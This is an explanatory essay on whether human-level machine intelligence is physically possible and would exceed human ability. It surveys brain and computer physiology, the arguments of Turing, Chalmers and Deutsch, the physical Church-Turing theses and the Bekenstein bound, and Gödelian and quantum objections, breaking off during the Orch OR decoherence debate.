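# Whether a human-level machine intelligence is physically possible, and whether it would easily exceed human ability

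## What the two claims say, and the facts about brains and computers they rest on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical skilled adult, though researchers also define it in other ways. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer, but the term is newer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001.

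Two claims about human-level machine intelligence often appear together. The possibility claim is that no law of nature prevents a machine of non-biological parts from matching skilled people across intellectual work. The superiority claim is that a machine that matched people would then easily surpass them, because it could store nearly everything exactly, retrieve it at once and run faster than a brain. "Easily" implies that ordinary properties of computer hardware would take the machine most of the way from matching people to surpassing them, with little further invention.

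Here, a thing is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, whether or not anyone knows how to build it or can afford to. A crewed voyage to Neptune is physically possible, though nobody can mount one today, but a radio signal that travels faster than light is not. Whether physics allows AGI, whether people can build it, and when they might do so are therefore separate questions. The last two don't arise if physics forbids AGI, and even if physics allows it, the design might still be too hard to find or too expensive to run. Alan Turing kept these questions apart in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He set aside how the computers of his day would perform and asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", and he gave his forecast of dates separately.

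In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version of the superiority claim. They list advantages that digital systems gain as computers improve: faster input and output (a current language model can take in several books within seconds), faster internal processing, a much larger working memory, the ability to move to better hardware, exact copying of a system, including what it has learned, and the sharing of experience between copies. They think it unlikely that machine intelligence would level off near the human level, at least if one counts groups of machines. They also list drawbacks of digital systems, including that analogue hardware could in principle use less energy. Another comes from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whose argument they report: people form deep abstractions because very little information can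 pass in and out of a human head, so a machine without this bottleneck might never need to form them.

Both claims are about what a machine can do. Whether a machine that passed every test would also have conscious experience is a separate dispute, and scientists have no agreed method for settling it.

### Which people, and which tasks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) provides a scale for comparing a system with a "typical skilled adult". It grades systems by performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, or the range of tasks they do that well. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms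 everyone. The comparison group depends on the task. For writing in English, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. AGI as defined above is the Competent level across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A narrow system can also rank high. The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman at that one task, and the general chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging.

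The scale's levels are loosely defined. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most"; they expect a very high percentage but probably not all, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, faults the scale for underspecifying how percentiles map to levels and for lacking a set procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. This vagueness matters more for disputes about whether a present system already qualifies than for the possibility claim, because it is hard to imagine a law of nature that would let a machine master 90 per cent of intellectual tasks but not 95.

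Changing which humans a machine is compared with changes the question much more. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A machine that reads X-rays badly could meet the standard set by the median member of that sample, who cannot read them at all, but not the standard set by the median radiologist. If the standard is the best expert, there is still a human brain that performs each task at that level. But no one person is in the top 1% at most intellectual tasks, so a machine that was would already exceed any individual in breadth. At the Superhuman level, above that, there is no human example.

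Genewein and colleagues set the most demanding standard. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts supply 100,000 person-years of work over ten years. A machine that thought exactly like one expert, but a thousand times faster, would supply 1,000 person-years in one year, so matching the group would take a hundred such machines even if the work divided perfectly. "Easily exceeding human ability" can therefore mean outperforming a school-leaver or an entire research field, and evidence that a machine could do one is weak evidence that it could do the other.

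Standards for human-level intelligence differ on whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues leave it out because they think it adds to a system's generality but isn't a precondition of AGI. Turing left it out for fairness, since he saw no point in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The psychologist Gary Marcus, however, has proposed that a machine should be able to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, and Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs they would test. If physical tasks such as cooking and plumbing count, the possibility claim also requires adequate sensors, motors and hands. The superiority claim becomes somewhat weaker, because thinking faster doesn't shorten physical processes such as boiling water.

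### How neurons signal

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly through short branches called dendrites and through its cell body, and sends its own signals along a fibre called an axon. An axon may be microscopic or run much of the length of the animal's body.

That output is a spike, a brief electrical and chemical disturbance that lasts about a thousandth of a second at any one point and travels down the axon. The axon supplies the power, so the spike does not fade as it travels. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch called the neuron "a distributed repeater". He put the spike's speed at roughly 1 to 150 metres per second, depending on the axon. Spikes are all-or-none, meaning that a stronger stimulus does not produce a larger one. After firing, the cell needs some milliseconds to recover, which limits how often it can fire.

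A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on the next. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A neuron may have thousands of these inputs, and it fires only when the right combination arrives close enough together in time. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and neuroscientists regard this as a main physical basis of memory.

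The nervous system only partly resembles a digital device. A spike either occurs or does not, like a one or a zero, but the exact timing of spikes can matter, the voltage inside a cell varies smoothly between spikes, and the chemistry around a synapse changes over seconds and hours.

### How computers work, and how networks learn

Turing divided a digital computer into a store, an executive unit and a control, a division that still applies. The store, now called memory, holds numbers in numbered positions. The executive unit performs simple operations on them. The control reads instructions, which are also kept in the store as numbers, and carries them out in order. One of Turing's example instructions adds the number in position 6809 to the number in 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. Another makes the machine jump to a different instruction if a certain position contains zero. Such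 jumps let a short program repeat a procedure until some condition holds.

Computers are built from transistors, which are switches that let one electrical signal turn another on or off. A small group of transistors can add two binary digits because the rule needs only yes-or-no decisions. The sum digit is 1 if the two digits differ, and the carry digit is 1 if both are 1. Larger circuits repeat these steps to add longer numbers. In a modern processor, a clock signal synchronizes the transistors, ticking more than a billion times per second.

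Each place in memory has an address, and the processor fetches a number by giving that address. A memory's latency is the delay before the number arrives, and its bandwidth is the amount of data it can deliver per second. Designers trade both against size, putting a small amount of fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits and a much larger amount of slower memory farther away.

Turing pointed out that, unlike most machines, a single digital computer can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between distinct states, given enough storage, enough speed and the right program. He did not think the brain was strictly a machine of that sort, so a further argument is needed to show that a computer could mimic a brain.

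An artificial neural network is a program of this general kind, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit in it takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is another adjustable number that shifts the total. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and b is zero. The total is 0.9. A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this unit passes 0.9 to the next layer. A large network does such calculations with billions of weights or more.

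Training sets those weights automatically, starting from random values. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. In a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and the model learns to predict the next token. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Its context window is the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. The model therefore draws on information in its weights, which normally stay fixed after training, and in the text in its context window.

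### Brain and computer side by side

The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates. The middle column describes a transistor machine of the late 1950s, when people first made this comparison in detail.

| | Human brain | Transistor computer, late 1950s | Large AI processor, mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ neurons, each with up to thousands of synapses | a few thousand transistors | about 10¹¹ transistors |
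| Signalling rate | up to a few hundred spikes per second in most neurons | 1 to 10 million switchings per second | 1 to 2 billion clock beats per second |
| Signal speed | 1 to 150 m/s | about 10⁸ m/s in wire | about 10⁸ m/s in cable and optical fibre, less in the finest wires on the chip |
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | a few hundred watts | about 1,000 watts |
| Volume | a little over 1 litre | 30 to 100 litres | about 1 cm³ of silicon; 10 litres or more with its share of the server |

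The rows compare unlike things. A transistor is a single switch, whereas a neuron responds to the combined effect of thousands of inputs, and a unit in an artificial network is a calculation that uses many transistors. Large AI systems also run on many processors at once.

### Early statements of the claims

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The game tests how closely a machine resembles a person and would hide any superior ability. In one sample exchange, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer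 that is wrong by 100, perhaps to pass as a person.

Turing thought that writing the program would be harder than achieving the necessary storage or speed. He reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought 10⁹ digits, about half of what he took the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain, would be enough for the imitation game. Machine parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a "margin of safety" to absorb inefficiencies. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write the program, so he suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it. He hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

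The mathematician John von Neumann compared neurons with artificial parts in *The Computer and the Brain*, an unfinished text published in 1958. He wrote it for lectures that Yale invited him early in 1955 to give the following spring, according to his wife Klara's account in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, but illness prevented him from giving them. He estimated that artificial parts were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster than neurons, while neurons used 10⁸ to 10⁹ times less space and power. From these figures he calculated that brain tissue could perform about 10⁴ times as many elementary actions as a machine of the same volume in the same time. He warned against reading too much into that ratio, because some steps need the results of earlier ones, so many slow parts cannot always replace a few fast ones. A machine that does in sequence what a brain does all at once also needs extra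 memory for the intermediate results.

The statistician I. J. Good stated the superiority claim in full strength in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He went beyond Turing's margin of safety by inferring that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good also thought the hardware mattered. He valued very cold circuits for their low power consumption, and he expected no ultraintelligent machine on the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

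## The argument from physics that a machine could match a person

At least one kind of object, the human brain, already has human-level general intelligence, and the main argument for the possibility claim starts from it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain is a physical system, and a person's intellectual abilities result from physical processes in it.
2. A machine of non-biological parts can reproduce those processes, or at least the features of them on which the abilities depend.
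3. The machine can do this with finite amounts of matter, energy and time.
4. Therefore, no law of nature prevents a machine from having those abilities.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

The evidence that the brain is a physical system comes from biology. Strokes in particular places remove particular abilities, such as speech, and anaesthetic drugs stop thought. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds that every organ of the body appears to be a complex system of law-governed parts, and that the brain is no exception. The premise would fail if something non-physical altered what neurons do, as Descartes thought the soul did. Neurons would then sometimes fire without a sufficient physical cause, and physiologists have found no such cases. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness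 is something beyond the physical, but he sees little evidence for the strong form that this objection requires, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The premise about reproducing the brain's processes covers only those that shape a person's answers, namely the signals between cells and the lasting changes that learning makes. A machine can leave out other processes, such as feeding cells and fighting infections. Intellectual work done in simulation also produces real results. Although a simulated rainstorm is not wet, as Chalmers (2014) remarks in *Mind Uploading*, a proof that a simulated mathematician writes down is still a proof. The premise would fail if some ability depended on a process that only living tissue could carry out.

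A human brain needs only finite resources, about 1.5 kilograms of tissue and at most 20 watts of power. A machine that got the same results by another method might need far more. It would need infinite resources if the abilities depended on infinitely precise quantities or infinitely many steps. Even if its requirements were finite, it could not be built if they exceeded what the observable universe contains.

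A machine that matched one person would not yet be an AGI, because no single person is competent at most skilled work. A machine could become one by containing the equivalents of many people and passing each task to the right one. This might take thousands of times the resources, but the amount would still be finite.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers turns the argument into a prediction. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it within centuries, and that if they do, there will be human-level AI. He concludes that there will be human-level AI within centuries unless something stops people from using that capacity, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He calls such obstacles "defeaters".

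Chalmers defines emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Small differences in a brain's state may grow quickly, so an emulation of a particular woman would probably soon say things that she does not. But she too would have said different things if she had eaten a different breakfast, and she would have been no less able. The emulation therefore only has to stay within the range of what such a brain might do.

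The step most open to dispute is the capacity to emulate. Chalmers derives it from the claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics emulates the machine. He then argues that emulation would produce AI by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. This sets aside the objection of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a perfect emulation might still lack a mind.

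He also argues from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and faster. One could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. The argument also gives weaker support for a non-biological mind than the argument from emulation does, because evolution worked only with living tissue. It is most useful against the suggestion that the design of a human-level intelligence is too hard for any process to find.

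Emulation alone would take a machine only to the human level because, as Chalmers points out, improving a brain emulation beyond a certain point does not make it more intelligent. Any further gain would have to come from faster hardware, many emulations working together, or changes to the emulated brain, so the claim that machines would exceed human ability needs a separate argument.

### Deutsch's principle

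Chalmers's claim about simulating microphysics has a precise precursor in the physicist David Deutsch's *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing had proposed that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and unlimited memory, can compute every function that people would naturally regard as computable. Deutsch found this too vague and replaced it with the physical principle that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that finite resources can realise.

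A simulation is perfect in this sense if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could statistically distinguish it from the original. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on a finite part of the machine, and the rule for the motion can be stated finitely.

A Turing machine in a world of classical physics would not meet this standard, because a classical particle's position can be any number in a continuous range, and there are more such numbers than possible inputs to a Turing machine. So Deutsch described a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can be 0, 1 or a blend of the two. He proved that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with a finite number of states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty).

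He first showed that ordinary computing steps, together with eight simple operations on single bits, let the machine carry out any quantum evolution of any finite number of bits as accurately as one likes. To make the simulation perfect, he used the fact that no real system is completely isolated, so its surroundings always disturb it a little. For any way such a system might evolve, the computer can exactly produce others close to it. By choosing among these at random, with the right probabilities, it reproduces the statistics of the original. Similarly, a device that can make an event happen with probability 0.70 or 0.72 can achieve 0.71 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two settings.

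This proof assumes that quantum theory is correct and puts no limit on the computer's memory or running time. It also leaves open whether all real systems have finite-dimensional state spaces. Deutsch wrote in 1985 that whether nature obeys his principle "must remain open" until physicists know more about the universe's states and dynamics. By 2012 he was more confident, writing in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website that AGI "must be possible" because the universality of computation "follows from the known laws of physics". His earlier caution still seems right for the whole universe, including black holes, but his later confidence is easier to defend for brains, because they are ordinary matter at body temperature, which physicists understand far better.

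An emulation need not run on a quantum computer. A Turing machine can compute every function of whole numbers that Deutsch's machine can. An ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities for a finite quantum system to any accuracy, then use random numbers to pick an outcome. This may be hopelessly slow, since each additional quantum bit can double how many numbers the computer must track, but it is possible in principle.

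### The bold and modest theses

Deutsch's principle is one of several claims called the physical Church-Turing thesis. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, sorts them into bold and modest forms. Under a bold thesis, a Turing machine can compute any physical process. Under the modest thesis, it can compute any function that a physical system can compute. He adds that a process counts as computing only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the function's values. A planet's orbit falls under the bold thesis but not the modest one, because nobody is using the planet to compute anything.

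Simulating a brain on a digital computer requires the bold thesis to be true of brains, but not of every physical system. Copeland and Shagrir give the most suitable wording in *Physical Computability Theses*: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Several things might make that false, and the question is whether any of them would matter for a brain.

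One objection is that if physical quantities vary continuously, most processes turn one uncomputable number into another, which Piccinini argues no Turing machine can do. Copeland and Shagrir reply that their version of the thesis requires only approximation. Approximation is surely enough for a brain, because cells are noisy and the noise would swamp any effect that depended on the thirtieth decimal place of a voltage.

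Randomness is a more serious problem for the bold thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a radioactive sample that produces a 1 for each time interval in which an atom decays and a 0 for each interval in which none does. If the decays are truly random and go on forever, almost certainly no Turing machine could generate the sequence, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences and only countably many programs. Brains may contain random events too. But skill at algebra does not depend on one particular random sequence, and a computer attached to its own radioactive sample could match the statistics of the brain's random events.

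The remaining challenges are further from biology. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into an uncomputable result. The starting condition is so contrived that the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky doubted it would ever arise naturally. Other authors have designed a pair of computers near a huge rotating black hole, arranged so that one computes forever while the other waits an hour for the answer. If anyone could build this system, it would arguably refute the modest thesis as well as the bold one, but nothing in the brain resembles it.

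Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether the theses are true, but the argument about brains could hold even if they are false. Uncomputable physics near a black hole would refute the bold thesis without affecting brains. Even an uncomputable process in the brain would not undermine the argument if it made no difference to what people can do.

The modest thesis also gives some indirect support to the view that a machine could match a person. Suppose people had an intellectual ability that no computer could match, however large and fast. If they could reliably apply it to problems set by someone else and write down the answers, a brain would be close to a usable device for computing the uncomputable, which would count against the modest thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every mechanism people have built so far to compute functions on whole numbers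 or strings of symbols computes only what a Turing machine can.

None of this implies that the brain is itself a computer. A computer model can approximate a storm even though the storm is not running a program. Computationalism, the view that inner computations explain mental capacities, is a separate hypothesis about how brains work. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) argues that the Church-Turing thesis does not support it. Evidence against computationalism would not show that simulation is impossible.

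### Replacing the neurons one by one

Chalmers describes a version of a thought experiment that makes the premise about reproducing the brain's processes more concrete. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron in a living brain, learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour and then takes its place. It receives the same signals as the old cell and sends the same signals to the same neighbours, so the rest of the brain works as before. The same device, or another like it, then replaces the next neuron. After about 10¹¹ replacements, no biological neurons are left, and the person's behaviour has not changed at any stage.

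The reasoning works only if each replacement is accurate enough that the errors do not add up. It also depends on a device being able to do a neuron's job, which Chalmers explicitly assumes. The brain's other components, such as the chemistry around the synapses, must be replaceable too if they affect behaviour. A replacement must also keep pace with the living cells around it, whereas Deutsch's proof sets no limit on how long a simulation can take. The thought experiment is therefore not independent evidence for the premise. It is useful because a sceptic who thinks the final machine would be less able than the original person has to say which component cannot be replaced and what that component does.

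Chalmers uses the same story to argue about consciousness. If the final machine were not conscious, consciousness must have disappeared along the way. It would be strange if it vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or if it faded gradually while the person behaved exactly as before and noticed nothing. He concludes that it most plausibly stays throughout. People who hold that consciousness is essentially biological reject this conclusion, but they can still accept that the behaviour would be unchanged.

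### Two routes to the machine

In the replacement story, the new part could be a digital computer, an analogue circuit, a quantum device or something nobody has thought of, as long as it does the old part's job. People could therefore get from a brain to a machine either by simulating the brain on a digital computer or by building other hardware that performs the same functions directly.

The argument does not require AI to be computational, which matters if brains turn out to do something uncomputable. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that they do, through quantum processes that follow no algorithm. If he is right, digital computers could not produce human-level AI. But Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, and that engineers could in principle build artificial systems that exploit the same processes.

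A machine built from other hardware could match a person unless something non-physical influences the brain or some physical process works only in living tissue. It is hard to see how a law of nature could limit a process to living tissue, because brains consist of the same kinds of atoms as everything else, and the known laws apply equally to atoms inside and outside cells. At worst, the replacement part might have to imitate a neuron's chemistry so closely that people would argue over whether to call it non-biological. Chalmers suggests, as a rough test, that a system is biological if it is organic and based on DNA.

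Several of the supposed advantages of machines, such as exact copying and perfect recall, are specific to digital machines. An analogue device drifts, and nobody can read out its state with complete precision. Under quantum theory, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. If a machine could match a person only by using analogue or quantum hardware, human-level machine intelligence would still be possible, but the claim that it would easily exceed human ability would lose some of its support.

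### How many states a brain can have

The premise about finite resources has support from an unexpected quarter, the physics of black holes. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information that a region of space can contain, given its size and its energy. For a sphere of radius R that holds a total energy E, the limit in bits is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and c is the speed of light. Most of an object's energy is in its mass, so E can be replaced by mc²:

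I ≤ 2πcRm / (ħ ln 2)

A brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and would fit into a sphere of radius 6.7 centimetres. The numerator is then 2π × (3.00 × 10⁸) × 0.067 × 1.5, or about 1.9 × 10⁸, and the denominator is about 7.3 × 10⁻³⁵, so the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

This upper limit is almost no help in estimating how much a brain remembers. Turing's highest estimate of the brain's storage was 10¹⁵ bits. Even a complete description of every molecule in the brain would fall far short of the limit, since the thermodynamic entropy of 1.5 kilograms of warm water corresponds to roughly 10²⁷ bits. Deutsch cited a looser form of the limit, which depends only on surface area and gives about 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits for the same sphere. He argued that, if the theory of black holes is trustworthy, this limit is evidence that real systems have the finite state spaces his proof requires.

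The argument depends on this number being finite. A system that can hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴² bits has at most 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴² distinguishable states, a number with nearly 10⁴² digits. In principle, a table could list, for each state and each possible sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of the muscle movements. (Quantum states can blend in any proportion, so the table would have to round them off, but it could do so to any desired precision.) A machine that only looked up entries in this table would behave as the person does.

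### Why the lookup table proves so little

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) reaches a similar result without relying on the physics of the brain. People judge one another to be conscious after a limited exchange, which he generously caps at 10²⁰ bits. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply a certain person would give at each point. The table would be finite, so a computer could in principle use it to pass Turing's test. So no theorem about what computers can do with unlimited resources could show that a machine must fail the test.

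But the table could never exist. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. A table with one bit for each possible conversation would reach that limit when the conversations were about 405 bits long, or some 50 characters of plain text. The table of brain states would be far larger. Filling in the entries would also require already knowing how the person would respond in every case, so the table would copy an ability without explaining how anything could acquire it.

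The lookup table therefore satisfies the premise about finite resources only technically. Aaronson concludes that the dispute must be about efficiency. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so doubling the length squares the number of entries. Someone who thinks machines cannot match people should claim that a computer can do essentially no better than this astronomically large table. Aaronson considers this claim coherent but sees no compelling evidence for it. He also thinks that, even if it were true, nobody could prove it with present mathematics.

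The brain itself is some evidence that the computation needed to imitate a person does not grow exponentially with the length of a conversation. A person who talks for two hours does not need a vastly larger brain than one who talks for one. If a computer can simulate each second of brain activity with a fixed amount of computation, two hours take twice as much as one. That fixed amount might still be enormous, particularly if brains relied on large-scale quantum effects that ordinary computers are slow to simulate. In that case, a quantum computer or other hardware of the same kind as the brain might need much less computation.

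People show no sign of hidden computational power that would make brains hard to simulate. Aaronson considers the NP-complete problems, puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but which no known method always solves quickly. If people could solve them quickly, they could also find the prime factors of enormous numbers, which they do much worse than computers. He grants that people are good at seeing patterns. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon in each, whereas the standard logic programs of 2011 would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps. This weakness of those programs would be an objection in principle only if no efficient program could ever notice such patterns, and nobody has shown that.

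### Cost, design and date

The argument from physics gives good reason to think that a machine could match a person, but it does not establish what resources the machine would need. A brain's mass and power consumption show what is enough for one kind of hardware. The computation needed for a digital simulation depends on how much detail it must include. A model that follows each neuron's signals needs vastly less computation than one that follows each molecule, and Deutsch's principle does not establish which of them would preserve the person's abilities.

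The argument from physics doesn't supply a design for such a machine. Someone could emulate a brain without understanding how it works, but would still need to know which details matter and have a way to record them. For any other kind of program, an efficient version might exist and yet be exponentially hard to find, a possibility Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai. Deutsch and Chalmers both thought the missing piece was the right program. Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay that progress depended on philosophy, because nobody could say what the program had to do to create new explanations. In 2010, Chalmers considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware and wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. The design has since become less mysterious. Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe the likely form of a human-level system as more concrete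 than ever, though not certain.

Physics rules out very few dates for the arrival of human-level AI, so estimates of when it will arrive have to come from forecasting. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it before 2040. Genewein and colleagues think it may come within a decade, but they allow that it could take longer and that progress with present methods could reach its limits by 2030.

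## Arguments that brains do something machines cannot

Few critics of machine intelligence deny that the brain is a physical system. Most dispute the next premise of the argument from physics, that a machine could reproduce the processes human abilities depend on. Others argue that building such a machine would take an impossible amount of computation, or that it would understand nothing however well it performed.

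### Gödel's theorem

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved a result about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine could check every proof. For any formal system F that can express ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. A proof of G in F would make F inconsistent, meaning that F would prove both a statement and its negation. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

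The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanism in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some computer program captures everything a mathematician could ever establish. Its outputs are then the theorems of a formal system F.
2. The mathematician reasons soundly, so F is consistent.
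3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning works against any other program.

The trouble is in the second and third steps. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and people are not known to be consistent reasoners. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system on axioms he took to be evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. A program that matched a mathematician would make mistakes of this kind and sometimes correct them. It could even assert its own Gödel sentence. The theorem implies only that its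 assertions, taken together, would then be inconsistent, as a person's may well be.

Turing answered an early version of the objection in 1950 by saying that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limits, and that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's failures. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this does not show that he is less intelligent.

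Penrose replies that mathematicians' errors are slips they can recognise and correct, and that their underlying understanding is sound. But a procedure can be sound even if its user cannot know that it is sound. Penrose thinks it unlikely that natural selection gave people such a procedure, since their ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. Those ancestors had no use for uncomputable mathematical insight either, so this argument hardly favours his view.

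In 1994, Penrose offered a version meant to close the gap. Suppose I am a formal system F, and I know that my reasoning is sound. I can then add the statement "I am F" to F, conclude that the enlarged system is also sound, and so accept its Gödel sentence, which that system cannot prove. But I reached that sentence using only the enlarged system, which is a contradiction, so I am not F. Chalmers answered in a 1995 review that assuming one knows one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine, so that is the assumption to give up.

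In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He favoured the first possibility, but his theorem does not prove either one.

### Quantum effects in neurons

Having concluded that understanding is not computable, Penrose needed a physical process that no computer could simulate. He looked for one in quantum theory, in which an object can be in a superposition, a blend of two or more states. He conjectured that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one state after a time

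t = ħ / E

where E is the gravitational energy it would take to pull the superposed masses apart, and that the result of the collapse is not computable. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he located these collapses in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that act as scaffolding inside cells. They named the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe how its demands have changed. The original version required about 2 × 10¹⁰ molecules of tubulin, the protein in microtubules, to stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds. Since 2014, the theory has also allowed collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds, but these require about 10¹⁵ molecules.

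Any contact with the surroundings tends to destroy a superposition, a process physicists call decoherence. The brain is warm, wet and crowded, so decoherence should be fast. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast, starting with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a long axon fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition each ion would be on both sides at once. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to fix which side an ion is on. Tegmark found that with a million ions exposed to collisions, the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas firing takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds. Even if a neuron needed only one ion to cross, it would decohere in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

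He modelled a kink in the electrical charge that travels along a microtubule, and found that a superposition of two kink positions would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is more than ten orders of magnitude longer, so he concluded that the brain processes behind them are classical.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept Tegmark's conclusion about firing neurons, which Orch OR never needed in superposition, but reject his conclusion about microtubules. Orch OR superposes two shapes of a tubulin molecule, not the travelling kink Tegmark assumed, so the two positions of each atomic nucleus are only about the width of a nucleus apart. That is about ten million times less than the separation Tegmark used, and in his formula the superposition's duration is inversely proportional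 to the separation. With smaller corrections for how charge is spread over the molecule and how water weakens electrical forces, they calculate that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. If a gel of the protein actin kept disturbances about ten times farther away, it would last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

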